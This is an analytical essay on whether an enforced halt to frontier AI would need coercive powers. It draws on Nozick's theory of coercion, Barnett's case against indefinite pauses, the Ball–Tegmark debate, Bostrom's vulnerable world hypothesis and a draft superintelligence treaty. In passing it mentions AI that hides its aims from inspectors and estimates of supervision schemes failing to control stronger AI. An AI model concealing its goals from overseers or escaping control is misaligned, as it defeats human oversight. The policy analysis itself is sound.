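# Whether an Enforced Halt to Frontier AI Needs the Coercion It Is Meant to Prevent

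## What a halt to frontier AI would be, and what counts as coercion

An enforced halt to frontier AI is a suspension of work on the most capable AI systems, backed by some means of stopping companies and states that want to continue. Researchers, campaigners and a few legislators have proposed halts because they fear that AI far more capable than humans could kill people or take away their control over their own affairs. Critics object that anyone able to stop every laboratory and government from training a large model would hold great power over them, and that such an enforcer might not make the world safer or freer. Defenders reply that a halt would need no more coercion than other arms control does.

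Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Companies train these systems by running a program that adjusts billions of numerical settings against very large bodies of data until the system performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. It matters for planning a halt because large amounts of compute need specialised chips, buildings and electricity, which inspectors can count more easily than ideas. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and so far as anyone has shown, no such system exists. The word is now also used more loosely. In September 2026 President Trump ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*,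 so when he promised the United Nations to encourage superintelligence he was probably talking about AI in general.

### Three forms of halt

A company can pause voluntarily by stopping a training run or withholding a finished model, as OpenAI did at times in 2026, but its decision binds nobody else. An open letter of 2023, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes in a draft bill, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Its signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". They evidently did not rely on goodwill alone, since they asked governments to "institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

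A national law binds every company within one state's jurisdiction. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill for such a law in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and review procedures running. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves it. The summary's definition of superintelligence includes systems that merely match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which on a loose reading might already cover products on sale. A wider definition would expose more people to these penalties. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according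 to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). An earlier Sanders bill, printed by the U.S. Senate (2026) in March, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI.

Neither kind of law affects a laboratory in a country that has not passed one, except through outside pressure. The Sanders–Casar summary lists export controls as one form of such pressure. An international treaty would close this gap by committing states to hold back together. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a former British minister, argues that Britain should lead the way to one. He cites nuclear and chemical weapons agreements as proof that rivals can agree even in bad times, but he does not say what should happen to a state that stays out. Aaron Scher and colleagues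 have drafted the text of a treaty.

The best-known demand for a halt, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, leaves all three forms open because it does not specify who would impose the prohibition or how. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published it in October 2025. Its early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported, and it has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Because the prohibition would end when those conditions are met, it is strictly a moratorium (a suspension for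 a fixed time or until stated conditions are met) rather than a ban, which has no planned end. "Halt" here covers any moratorium.

Governments in late 2026 were far from this. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked for mandatory testing, common standards and perhaps an international institution, but not a halt. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list of supporters when The Jakarta Post reviewed it in *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He and President Xi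 Jinping did agree that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, they did not put this in a written statement.

### Coercion and its neighbours

To coerce someone is to get them to act, or to refrain, by a credible threat to make them worse off if they do otherwise. This definition derives from the philosopher Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* sets out his conditions. One party, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing A when P knowingly threatens to do something if Q does A, and the threat makes A substantially less attractive to Q. P must make the threat for that purpose and intend Q to understand it, and Q must refrain from A at least partly because of the threat. A bluff can therefore coerce Q if Q believes it and gives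 way, even if P could never have carried out the threat.

Whether someone is "worse off" depends on the baseline. Nozick compared the threatened outcome with the normal and expected course of events, where "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what morality requires. The two meanings give the same baseline when a robber demands money at gunpoint, because people are not usually shot for keeping their wallets and do not deserve to be. They give different baselines in Nozick's harder case, in which a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will not do so tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. This looks like an offer when compared with what usually happens, but it is plainly a threat when compared with what morality requires. Nozick suggested, with some hesitation, that when the baselines differ one should use whichever course of events the person addressed would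 prefer, and by that test the owner is making a threat.

Anderson (2010) observes in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* that most later accounts follow this line. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, he calls them "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by the change in the threatened person's situation. The sorting of cases below relies on Nozick's account, which is good enough for that purpose. But it leaves out how much power the enforcer holds when he is threatening nobody, which troubles critics of halts.

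Suppose a state wants more AI chips than a halt would allow, and a coalition of other states tells its government that it will freeze the state's assets abroad if the chips are installed. The government had good reason to expect that those assets would be left alone and, let us assume, a right to have them left alone, so both baselines give the same answer. If the government drops the plan for fear of the freeze, the coalition has coerced it. Nozick wrote about single persons, however, and when the target is a state, those who decide are often not those who would suffer the loss.

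Suppose instead that the coalition boards the ship and takes the chips, or wrecks the data center with a cyberattack. This is force, which removes an option by direct physical action, whereas a threat attaches a penalty to it. Coercion and force can occur separately. If a threat deters the purchase, the coalition doesn't need to board the ship, and a surprise attack involves no prior threat. But the two are connected, because nobody will believe a coalition's threats for long if it never carries them out.

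The coalition might also only monitor the state, by studying satellite pictures of its data centers, reading customs records and asking to send inspectors. Surveillance alone is not coercion, because it leaves the government as free to install the chips as before. When parties to an agreement check one another's compliance this way, it is usually called verification. People may have good reason to resent being watched, and an enforcer who knows where the chips are can target threats better, but those are separate objections that need separate evidence.

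It is harder to say whether withholding a benefit is coercive. Suppose the country that makes the chips declines to sell them. Something close to this happened on 16 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers and two Chinese ministries objected, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A flat refusal cannot coerce in Nozick's sense, however much it hurts the buyer, because the seller attaches no condition that the buyer could meet. If the seller says "no more chips unless you join the halt", there is a condition, and whether this is a threat depends on the baseline. Philosophers' examples support both answers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, a dealer threatens to cut off a regular, addicted customer unless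 the customer carries out an assault, which most people would call a threat. The same notes mention a shopkeeper who fails to give his goods away, and any theory that counts this as threatening his customers is mistaken. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's baseline itself, using the example of a merchant who raises his prices. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that the merchant leaves his customers worse off than they had come to expect, yet has only made them a poorer offer.

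A state with no previous supply and no claim to one is like the shopkeeper's customer. A state that built its industry around a steady supply, at the seller's invitation, is closer to the addict, and cutting it off to extract obedience looks like coercion even though the seller merely stops doing something. The economic measures proposed for a halt therefore should not all be classified the same way. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asks every country to shut its market to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A newcomer shut out this way loses an opportunity, while an established company loses a business it already has.

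Finally, the state may have signed a treaty that caps its chips, admits inspectors and sets a penalty for breach. The penalty is still a threat, because the state will be worse off if it exceeds the cap. But a government that accepted the cap in return for the same restraint by others has little ground to complain. A government that signed under threat has still been coerced indirectly, and a state that never joined has accepted nothing. A state that enforces the treaty will also coerce people who were never asked, such as an engineer it imprisons for training a forbidden model, just as it coerces everyone subject to criminal law. The Sanders–Casar summary compares its prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which few people regard as tyranny. If coercion alone were enough to condemn a halt, it would also condemn those laws.

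### The charge against enforced halts

The critics therefore need to say more than that a halt involves threats. Set out in steps, their charge runs like this:

1. A halt will hold only if someone can stop those who refuse to join it.
2. To stop a determined refuser, above all a state, the enforcer must watch it closely, threaten it with serious harm and sometimes carry out the threat.
3. The purpose of a halt is to spare people from coercive power of that kind.
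4. An enforced halt therefore subjects people to the thing from which it should spare them.
5. A policy that does this is either wrong in itself or bound to defeat its own purpose.
6. So nobody should enforce a halt.

Step 5 combines two claims that need different support. The first is that the policy is morally inconsistent, because people who condemn coercive power may not use it themselves, however good the results. This is a claim about principle, so evidence about how enforcers behave would not settle it. The second is that the policy defeats itself, because its enforcer becomes the threat by acquiring so much power. This is a prediction, and whether it is true of a given institution depends on what powers the institution has and who can take them away.

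Critics often add that a halt cannot be enforced, because chips are too easy to hide or a nuclear-armed state is too dangerous to confront. This claim is not one of the six steps, and it seems to conflict with the prediction that the enforcer would abuse its power. If nobody can gather enough power to stop a determined state, nobody will have that power to abuse. A critic who holds both views needs to explain how both could be true, for instance by arguing that an enforcer would be too weak to stop China but strong enough to bully everyone else. A defender of the halt who refutes one of the three objections must still answer the other two. For example, proof that threats against a reckless state are morally permissible would not settle whether they would work, or whether the people who make them could be trusted afterwards.

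Step 3 matters more to the argument than it seems to, because supporters of a halt do not all want it for the same reason. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's Statement lists losses of freedom, civil liberties and control alongside national security risks and human extinction. The Sanders–Casar summary refers to the "disempowerment of humanity" and gives the overthrow of the US government as one example.

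If the aim is to prevent human extinction, step 3 is false and the argument fails. Being threatened with sanctions, or even having a data center bombed, is different in kind from everyone's death. Accepting such coercion to prevent extinction is no more contradictory than confining people to stop a plague. Whether the halt is justified then depends on how likely extinction is, how far the halt would reduce that risk, and how much harm enforcement would do. The predicted tyranny of the enforcer would be a terrible harm, but it would not defeat the purpose of the halt unless the enforcer's threats led to a war that killed on a comparable scale. Only the claim that a halt is impossible remains as strong when the aim is to prevent extinction.

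Suppose a halt aims to prevent rule by whoever controls the most capable AI, whether a company, a general or a government. (For the people living under it, rule by an AI system that nobody controls belongs here too.) The means and the harm are then the same in kind, because both give some people power over others who cannot easily resist. A critic may fairly ask why the halt's enforcer is better than the ruler it keeps out. But the two differ in degree, because a body that can forbid one narrow activity, and that its members can defund or dissolve, has less power than a government with a superintelligence at its disposal. How much less depends on what enforcement would require, which is where the two sides disagree most.

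The charge comes closest to a literal contradiction when the halt is meant to prevent coercion in general, because each threat that enforces the halt is then itself coercion. Someone who wants as little coercion as possible can still accept a small amount now to avert a large amount later, provided the forecast is sound. This trade-off is unacceptable to anyone who holds that one must never coerce, whatever others will do as a result.

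## The view that only extraordinary powers could enforce a halt

How much power a halt would give its enforcer depends on what enforcement would take. Some people on both sides of the debate believe that stopping everyone from developing frontier AI for decades would take powers that no government or international body has today. Most of them conclude that nobody should try. Others think the world may need such powers anyway, because a dangerous enough invention could do more harm than a world government would. Both groups assume that a halt would require these powers, but this is less certain than they think.

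### From a temporary pause to a lasting one

The researcher Matthew Barnett wrote *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) mainly for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He objected to legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. He gave such restrictions a 10 to 50 per cent chance of coming about. He was undecided about a brief pause.

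Barnett argues that a government could end up with an indefinite pause without intending one, mainly because a pause has to end on some evidence of safety, and many people worry about an AI that hides its aims from inspectors. If companies must prove that a system is safe, he doubts they could do so within decades. Chip makers would meanwhile keep improving their products, so AI could advance very suddenly once the pause ended. Governments would foresee this jump and delay ending the pause, and each delay would make the jump larger. People who oppose AI for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, would also defend the pause. His example is Germany, which declared a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident and later phased it out.

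Only some of the pauses in his other examples lasted. Biologists suspended work on recombinant DNA (genes spliced from different organisms) in 1974 and soon resumed it, and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, also ended. But the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning have remained in place. Since pauses do not always become permanent, the argument depends on the claim about proof.

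That claim is weaker if the terms of the halt are less strict. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for "broad scientific consensus", which is a much lower standard than proof. A reader who replied to Barnett suggested that experts could clear particular kinds of AI one at a time. Barnett answered that a moratorium, in the ordinary sense, means not building the technology at all until the moratorium ends. They disagree partly about what the word means, but a halt that lets regulators release systems one at a time is less likely to become permanent by accident.

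### What it would take to stop everyone

Barnett next claims that probably only a world government could sustain a long pause, because any country that broke the pause could grow rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. He compares this with tax havens. Most governments would gain if every country taxed capital at a reasonable rate, but havens survive because each profits by undercutting the others, and breaking an AI pause would be far more profitable. He adds that if some countries refused to join the world government, the others might have to go to war with them.

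Falling costs extend the problem from countries to individuals. Based on an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, Barnett estimates that about 10^24 FLOP should eventually be enough to train an AI of human ability. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in about thirty years. In 2023 that much computing cost around $1 million. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so on that trend the cost would fall to about $1,000 in 20 to 30 years.

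An enforcer could try to make chips more expensive. If an international ban raised the price of computing elevenfold, about three and a half halvings would cancel the rise, which would take seven to ten years on the same trend. Better algorithms would shorten this further. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose work Barnett cites, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halves about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty. If both trends held for AI in general, they would offset the elevenfold rise in only about two years.

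Better algorithms often come from small experiments and shared ideas, so stopping them would require policing "what is ordinarily considered free speech". Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he is unsure. He expects the damage to outlast the pause, and points out that decades of communist rule still affect how East Germans vote. Over centuries, people might even come to see technological stasis as natural and never build AI, though he does not think this particularly likely.

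This argument has two weak points. First, the price trends come from an industry with a vast number of paying customers, and a halt that covered chips would take away some of those customers, which might slow the trends. How well inspectors could keep up is a technical question. Second, the comparison with tax havens holds only for governments that expect to control the AI they build. A government that shared the fear behind the halt would not see a secret AI project as a way to get rich, because the AI could destroy its own country along with the others.

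Another reader told Barnett that people would give up a pause sooner than live in a police state, so campaigning for a pause adds little to the risk of tyranny. He replied that about 26 per cent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. That figure is poor evidence that voters in a free country would create an autocracy to stop people training AI models, and the reader's guess seems better for democracies. An autocracy that already watches its citizens closely would have less to give up by enforcing a pause.

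In the same exchange, in a comment that appears to be his, Barnett remarks that "it would be self-defeating to build a totalitarian state to stop totalitarianism". His case does not depend on this objection, because he says he would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. He wanted strong evidence first and in 2023 did not find it. GPT-4 seemed to him to grasp the nuances of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, and he expected commercial pressure to make later systems kind and patient. This is weak evidence about systems that act for hours without supervision. Instead of a pause, he favoured compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for deploying powerful systems.

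Other opponents of a pause combine two objections. They think governments will never agree on a global pause, because each could gain a military and economic lead by staying out or by cheating in secret. They also think a global pause would be a disaster if governments did achieve it, because the institutions that enforced it could become a permanent tyranny. The objections are consistent because, on their view, a pause fails unless some body has enough power to stop every AI project, and a body with that much power would be too powerful to remove.

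The fork leaves out shorter or narrower halts, such as an agreement among the few countries able to train frontier models. Its defenders reply that if only some countries paused, the least cautious researchers would move their work to places with looser rules, and the pausing countries would be tempted to attack before they fell behind. A partial halt therefore risks disorder and war, but these risks have little to do with tyranny.

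### Why chips are harder to police than uranium

Supporters of a halt often point to uranium, which governments control without watching everyone who uses electricity. Critics reply that this works because uranium has only two main uses, bombs and power stations, so inspectors can simply guard the fuel. AI chips, they say, are general-purpose, so two customers with the same hardware may be doing different things, one of them forbidden. To tell them apart, inspectors have to look at what each is computing, which exposes the private business of lawful users too.

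A specialist who advised the US government on chip export controls spent months looking for a technical way to detect only the dangerous computations, and concluded that there probably isn't one. One expert's failed search doesn't prove this, but it suggests that nobody should plan a halt that depends on finding such a method. The objection that a halt would require extraordinary powers applies mainly to controls that reach all users. As long as only very large clusters of chips can train a frontier model, an enforcer could inspect the owners of those clusters and ignore everyone else. Even the specialist accepts some export controls and some identity checks on buyers, but objects to stricter regimes because whoever ran them would control a resource that the whole economy needs, and might not give up that control at a time when many democracies are weakening.

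### Who would be allowed to build it

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has a similar fear for a different reason. He is less concerned with catching cheats than with how a halt would end. The fullest record of his argument is Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the transcript of a podcast debate in late 2025. Tegmark is an MIT professor and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

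Ball argues that somebody has to build a superintelligence, or at least large parts of it, and study it in a constrained setting to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do this, which would give it a monopoly on the technology. Because the ban would need international backing, Ball imagines "a global governmental cartel of some kind". He also distrusts the lawmakers who would set it up, who he says "have the monopoly on legitimate violence", and he does not want to give them new powers carelessly. In his worst case, a few people control "a tool of violence", a protected class lives off legal privileges, and a large underclass has little say over its own life. He believes licensing AI could make this outcome substantially more likely.

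Ball had made a related complaint on X when the Statement appeared. According to the blogger thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the text had ruled out superintelligence permanently. He was concerned by the condition that the prohibition should end once somebody had shown superintelligence to be safe. This makes sense, because a permanent ban needs no approved builder. His argument therefore applies only to moratoria, while Barnett's applies to halts that never end.

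Both arguments assume that nobody can show a superintelligence is safe without building one. If so, either nobody builds it and the halt goes on indefinitely, as Barnett fears, or an approved body builds it and gains the monopoly Ball describes. A temporary halt can avoid both outcomes only if evidence of safety can come from somewhere else, such as theory or tests on weaker systems.

In Shapira's transcript, Tegmark replied that a law need not mention superintelligence and could work like drug approval. The state would name the harms it will not accept, each company would have to show that its product keeps them small enough, and independent experts would judge the evidence. Many companies could compete to meet the standard, so no single body would have a monopoly. This answer is fair for ordinary frontier models but less convincing for superintelligence, because drug companies learn about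 side effects by giving the drug to people, and Tegmark does not want anyone to build a superintelligence before it can be controlled.

A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Tegmark and three students attempted a similar calculation for a popular plan to control superintelligence, in which weaker AI systems help people to supervise stronger ones. In their most optimistic scenario, control failed 92 per cent of the time. So researchers can learn something about a system's safety without building it.

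Ball also argued that a regulator of such a general technology would not limit itself to preventing catastrophes, because voters would want it to prevent job losses too, and industries threatened by AI would use it against their competitors. He added that he would not be very worried by a law under which the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he would not support it. He seems to object less to a narrow power to block models than to what an agency with that power would become.

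Several people challenged Ball's account of the alternatives. thezvi reports that the writer Scott Alexander asked why the arrangement Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Another respondent, thezvi reports, pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. thezvi rejects a choice between building superintelligence as soon as possible and creating a global body with "essentially unchecked power". He is right that Ball has not shown these to be the only options. But the Statement names no enforcer, so its supporters have not shown how anyone would keep an enforcer in check.

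A disagreement about the danger itself underlies this dispute. Ball told Shapira that the probability of AI taking control and killing large numbers of people was around 0.01 per cent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if governments impose no safety standards. With estimates so far apart, they would disagree about a halt even if they agreed on how to enforce it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 per cent or more. But he doubts that it would be all-powerful, and he fears that early regulation will lock society into a bad path. *what if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to an earlier essay of his, objects that an AI would not have to be omnipotent to wipe people out, only better than they are. That is a good answer to anyone who equates the danger with omnipotence,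 but it does not address Ball's further point in the interview that AI would take many years to gain access to factories, weapons and other physical systems, which would leave people time to react.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some people have accepted the need for extraordinary powers and wanted them used. Barnett's example is Bertrand Russell, a pacifist during the First World War, who argued between 1945 and 1948 for threatening Moscow with a nuclear strike unless it accepted a world government. Barnett tells the story as a warning, since the nuclear war that Russell thought inevitable never came and Russell changed his mind. But the war could have been likely even though it never happened. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had carried a one-in-three to one-in-two chance of nuclear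 war.

Bostrom's paper makes the most careful case for taking such powers seriously. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck and stresses that nobody can put a ball back.

To show what a black ball might be, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, some glass and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If bombs had been that easy to make, secrecy would have failed, because physics students everywhere would have rediscovered the method. Governments would have had to confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and pay informers, and they might still have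 lost many cities.

The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, Bostrom proposes, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features:

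- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have very varied motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He sorts the ways in which a technology could devastate such a world into four types.

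| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass and batteries | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Global governance |
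| Type-2b | Very many actors each gain by doing a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, plus policing if the acts are hard to observe |
| Type-0 | People use a technology in good faith, unaware that it will devastate the world | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter | More caution by everyone able to use it |

Bostrom places a race to build superintelligence under Type-2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless, so each developer has a reason to risk a catastrophe even though none of them wants one.

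### Four ways to make the world safer

In principle, people could avoid devastation by restricting technology, changing human motives, or making either the policing of individuals or the governance of states far more effective. Bostrom expects only limited help from the first two. He says that stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though it can make sense to give up especially dangerous lines of research, or to slow them down while protective technologies catch up. Changing motives would achieve little against Type-1 dangers, because a single determined person may be enough to cause devastation. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

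That leaves policing and governance. To show how far policing could go, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear around the neck. AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to officers, who can send a police unit or a drone. At about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. A governing institution faced with the first-strike problem could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors with whatever access they needed, or it could keep its own arsenal. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone else could in theory provide this governance.

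Barnett quotes Bostrom's "freedom tag" passage to illustrate what a world government might do to keep AI paused. But Bostrom wrote it about Type-1 dangers, which anyone might cause. As long as frontier AI needs huge data centers, only a few governments and companies can build it, which makes it a Type-2a problem. Bostrom is unsure that surveilling citizens would help with problems of that type. It might even make them worse, because states with firm control over their people have fought the bloodiest wars. An enforcer would need power over a few governments and companies, which is a great deal to ask, but it could have that power without making ordinary people wear tags.

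If training became as cheap as Barnett expects, AI would move into Type-1 or Type-2b, and the case for watching everyone would become much stronger. The powers a halt needs therefore depend on how long it lasts and how fast training costs fall in that time. Someone who thinks ten years would be enough to make AI safe can consistently support a halt and reject the police state, but that position is harder to defend for someone who wants to wait for centuries.

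### What Bostrom endorses, and some objections

Bostrom calls it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. If it is true, it is a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and he takes the strength of that reason to be roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. Other reasons may outweigh it, and he does not judge whether they do. He lists several, including that despots could use the new powers to protect themselves from rebellion, and that political progress might end for good if a bad ideology captured a world government.

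Bostrom argues that waiting is risky. International agreements can take decades, whereas a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. A government could build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but a later ruler would then have the means of "turnkey totalitarianism". Bostrom suggests designs that require several independent bodies to consent before the system operates. He also thinks that a well-meant system built in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny by preventing people from building a worse one in a panic.

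He presents these powers as a way to make continued technological development safe if the hypothesis is true, not as a way to halt it. A halt to frontier AI alone would be closer to the limited restrictions that he thinks can make sense, and he does not work out what enforcing such a halt would take. A critic who cites him to show that a halt requires a police state is relying on measures he describes for a much broader problem.

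One objection to the hypothesis is that it treats the enforcer as a remedy but doesn't count it among the dangers. States built the 70,000 nuclear warheads of the Cold War, and a world government with its own arsenal would be another powerful actor able to cause devastation, with no rival to deter it. Bostrom can answer that he openly set the drawbacks aside and warned readers not to think them weak, which is a sufficient defence of the paper. But anyone who wants to base a policy on it still has to weigh those drawbacks against the benefits.

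A second difficulty is that the hypothesis doesn't specify a technology or a date, so no run of harmless inventions could refute it. This matters less than it might seem, because people insure against fires without knowing when they will happen. But they need some idea of how likely a fire is, and the urn analogy provides no such estimate for AI, so it has to come from evidence about AI systems.

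A closely watched world would not obviously be better at protecting itself. Free inquiry produces vaccines and other defences as well as weapons, and Bostrom concedes that people under constant observation may become guarded and conventional. He would answer that some weapons, perhaps including nuclear weapons, have no adequate defence and that it is no use hoping someone will invent one. The case for extraordinary powers is therefore strongest for threats of this kind, and nobody yet knows whether superintelligence is one of them.

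Some who would accept a very long halt rely on a different argument, also from Bostrom. In earlier work he reasoned that a delay of over 10 million years could be worthwhile if it cut the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point, because so many people might live in the future. Barnett replies that this assumes two colonised galaxies are exactly twice as good as one, people alive today are replaceable, the distant future deserves full weight, and our descendants will still build something we would value. He especially doubts the last assumption, because if human values are so fragile that an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, they could also drift beyond recognition during a million years of waiting. The longest halts, which would need the most power to enforce, would therefore also offer the least assurance that what they protect would survive. This objection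 is much weaker against a halt of a few decades.

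## The view that ordinary treaty enforcement would be enough

Some of those who want a halt of a few decades think governments could enforce it with the powers they already use against nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out how in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains the full text of a draft treaty and notes on the precedents for each article. All four belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. (One of them, Peter Barnett, is not the Matthew Barnett who argued against an indefinite pause.) They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but they wrote it so that leaders who became alarmed would have something to negotiate over. They imagine governments reaching it in stages, starting with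 hotlines and voluntary disclosures.

### The comparison with nuclear controls

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, and Nate Soares, its president, make the political case on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* they point out that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and have used it, for example on chemical weapons. One more ban would matter a good deal to AI companies but would hardly change the state's power over its citizens. Nuclear arms treaties did not turn the countries that signed them into police states. Building the most advanced AI currently takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity that officials could find the few organisations able to do it and leave everyone else alone. For the average person, they argue, a ban need be no more invasive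 than the controls on nuclear weapons technology.

The ban they want would bind governments as well as companies. While the halt lasts, this seems to answer Dean Ball's worry that it would give some approved group a monopoly on superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues list the creation of "a globally-monitored AI development project" as one possible condition for ending the halt, and such a project is close to what Ball fears.

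The comparison with nuclear controls also depends on acting soon. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that in ten years people might be able to do serious AI development on a laptop, if chips and algorithms keep improving. Matthew Barnett extrapolated similar trends and concluded that a long pause would probably need a police state. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people drive these trends and can stop. That is a fair reply, but it means a halt has to cover research as well as data centers. Scher and colleagues agree, citing an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. They think that monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. Their draft therefore bans some AI research, along with publishing or teaching it. These bans could end a machine-learning researcher's career, though the average person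 might notice very little of them.

### What the draft would forbid

The treaty's members would form a coalition under an Executive Council, which at first would include only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues start with these two because they lead in AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if only these two countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The council can make new decisions only if both members agree. It appoints the head of a technical body that counts chips and approves training runs, and either country can veto the body's decisions. The head can change the main limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

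The council may admit more members. Until it does, the other states in the coalition can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote, and the United States and China can amend the treaty between themselves. A government that joined would therefore be consenting to rules that two other governments might later rewrite. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the Board of Governors that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board is much larger. Taiwan would be in an odder position, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty without joining. It already does this with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the agreement meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries.

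The draft limits training runs by the amount of computing they use:

- Nobody may carry out a run of more than 10^24 FLOP, unless the technical body makes an exception for something it considers safe.
- For a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must show the technical body its code and data, use only approved techniques, and wait until American and Chinese inspectors at the site agree in writing.
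- Anyone may carry out a smaller run without asking.

The top limit is 10^24 FLOP, and a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of existing models. The top limit is strict enough that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as much. Matthew Barnett estimated that the same amount should eventually be enough to train an AI of human ability. If he is right, the limit is safe only as long as nobody finds much better algorithms, and the treaty depends as heavily on its research ban as on its control of chips.

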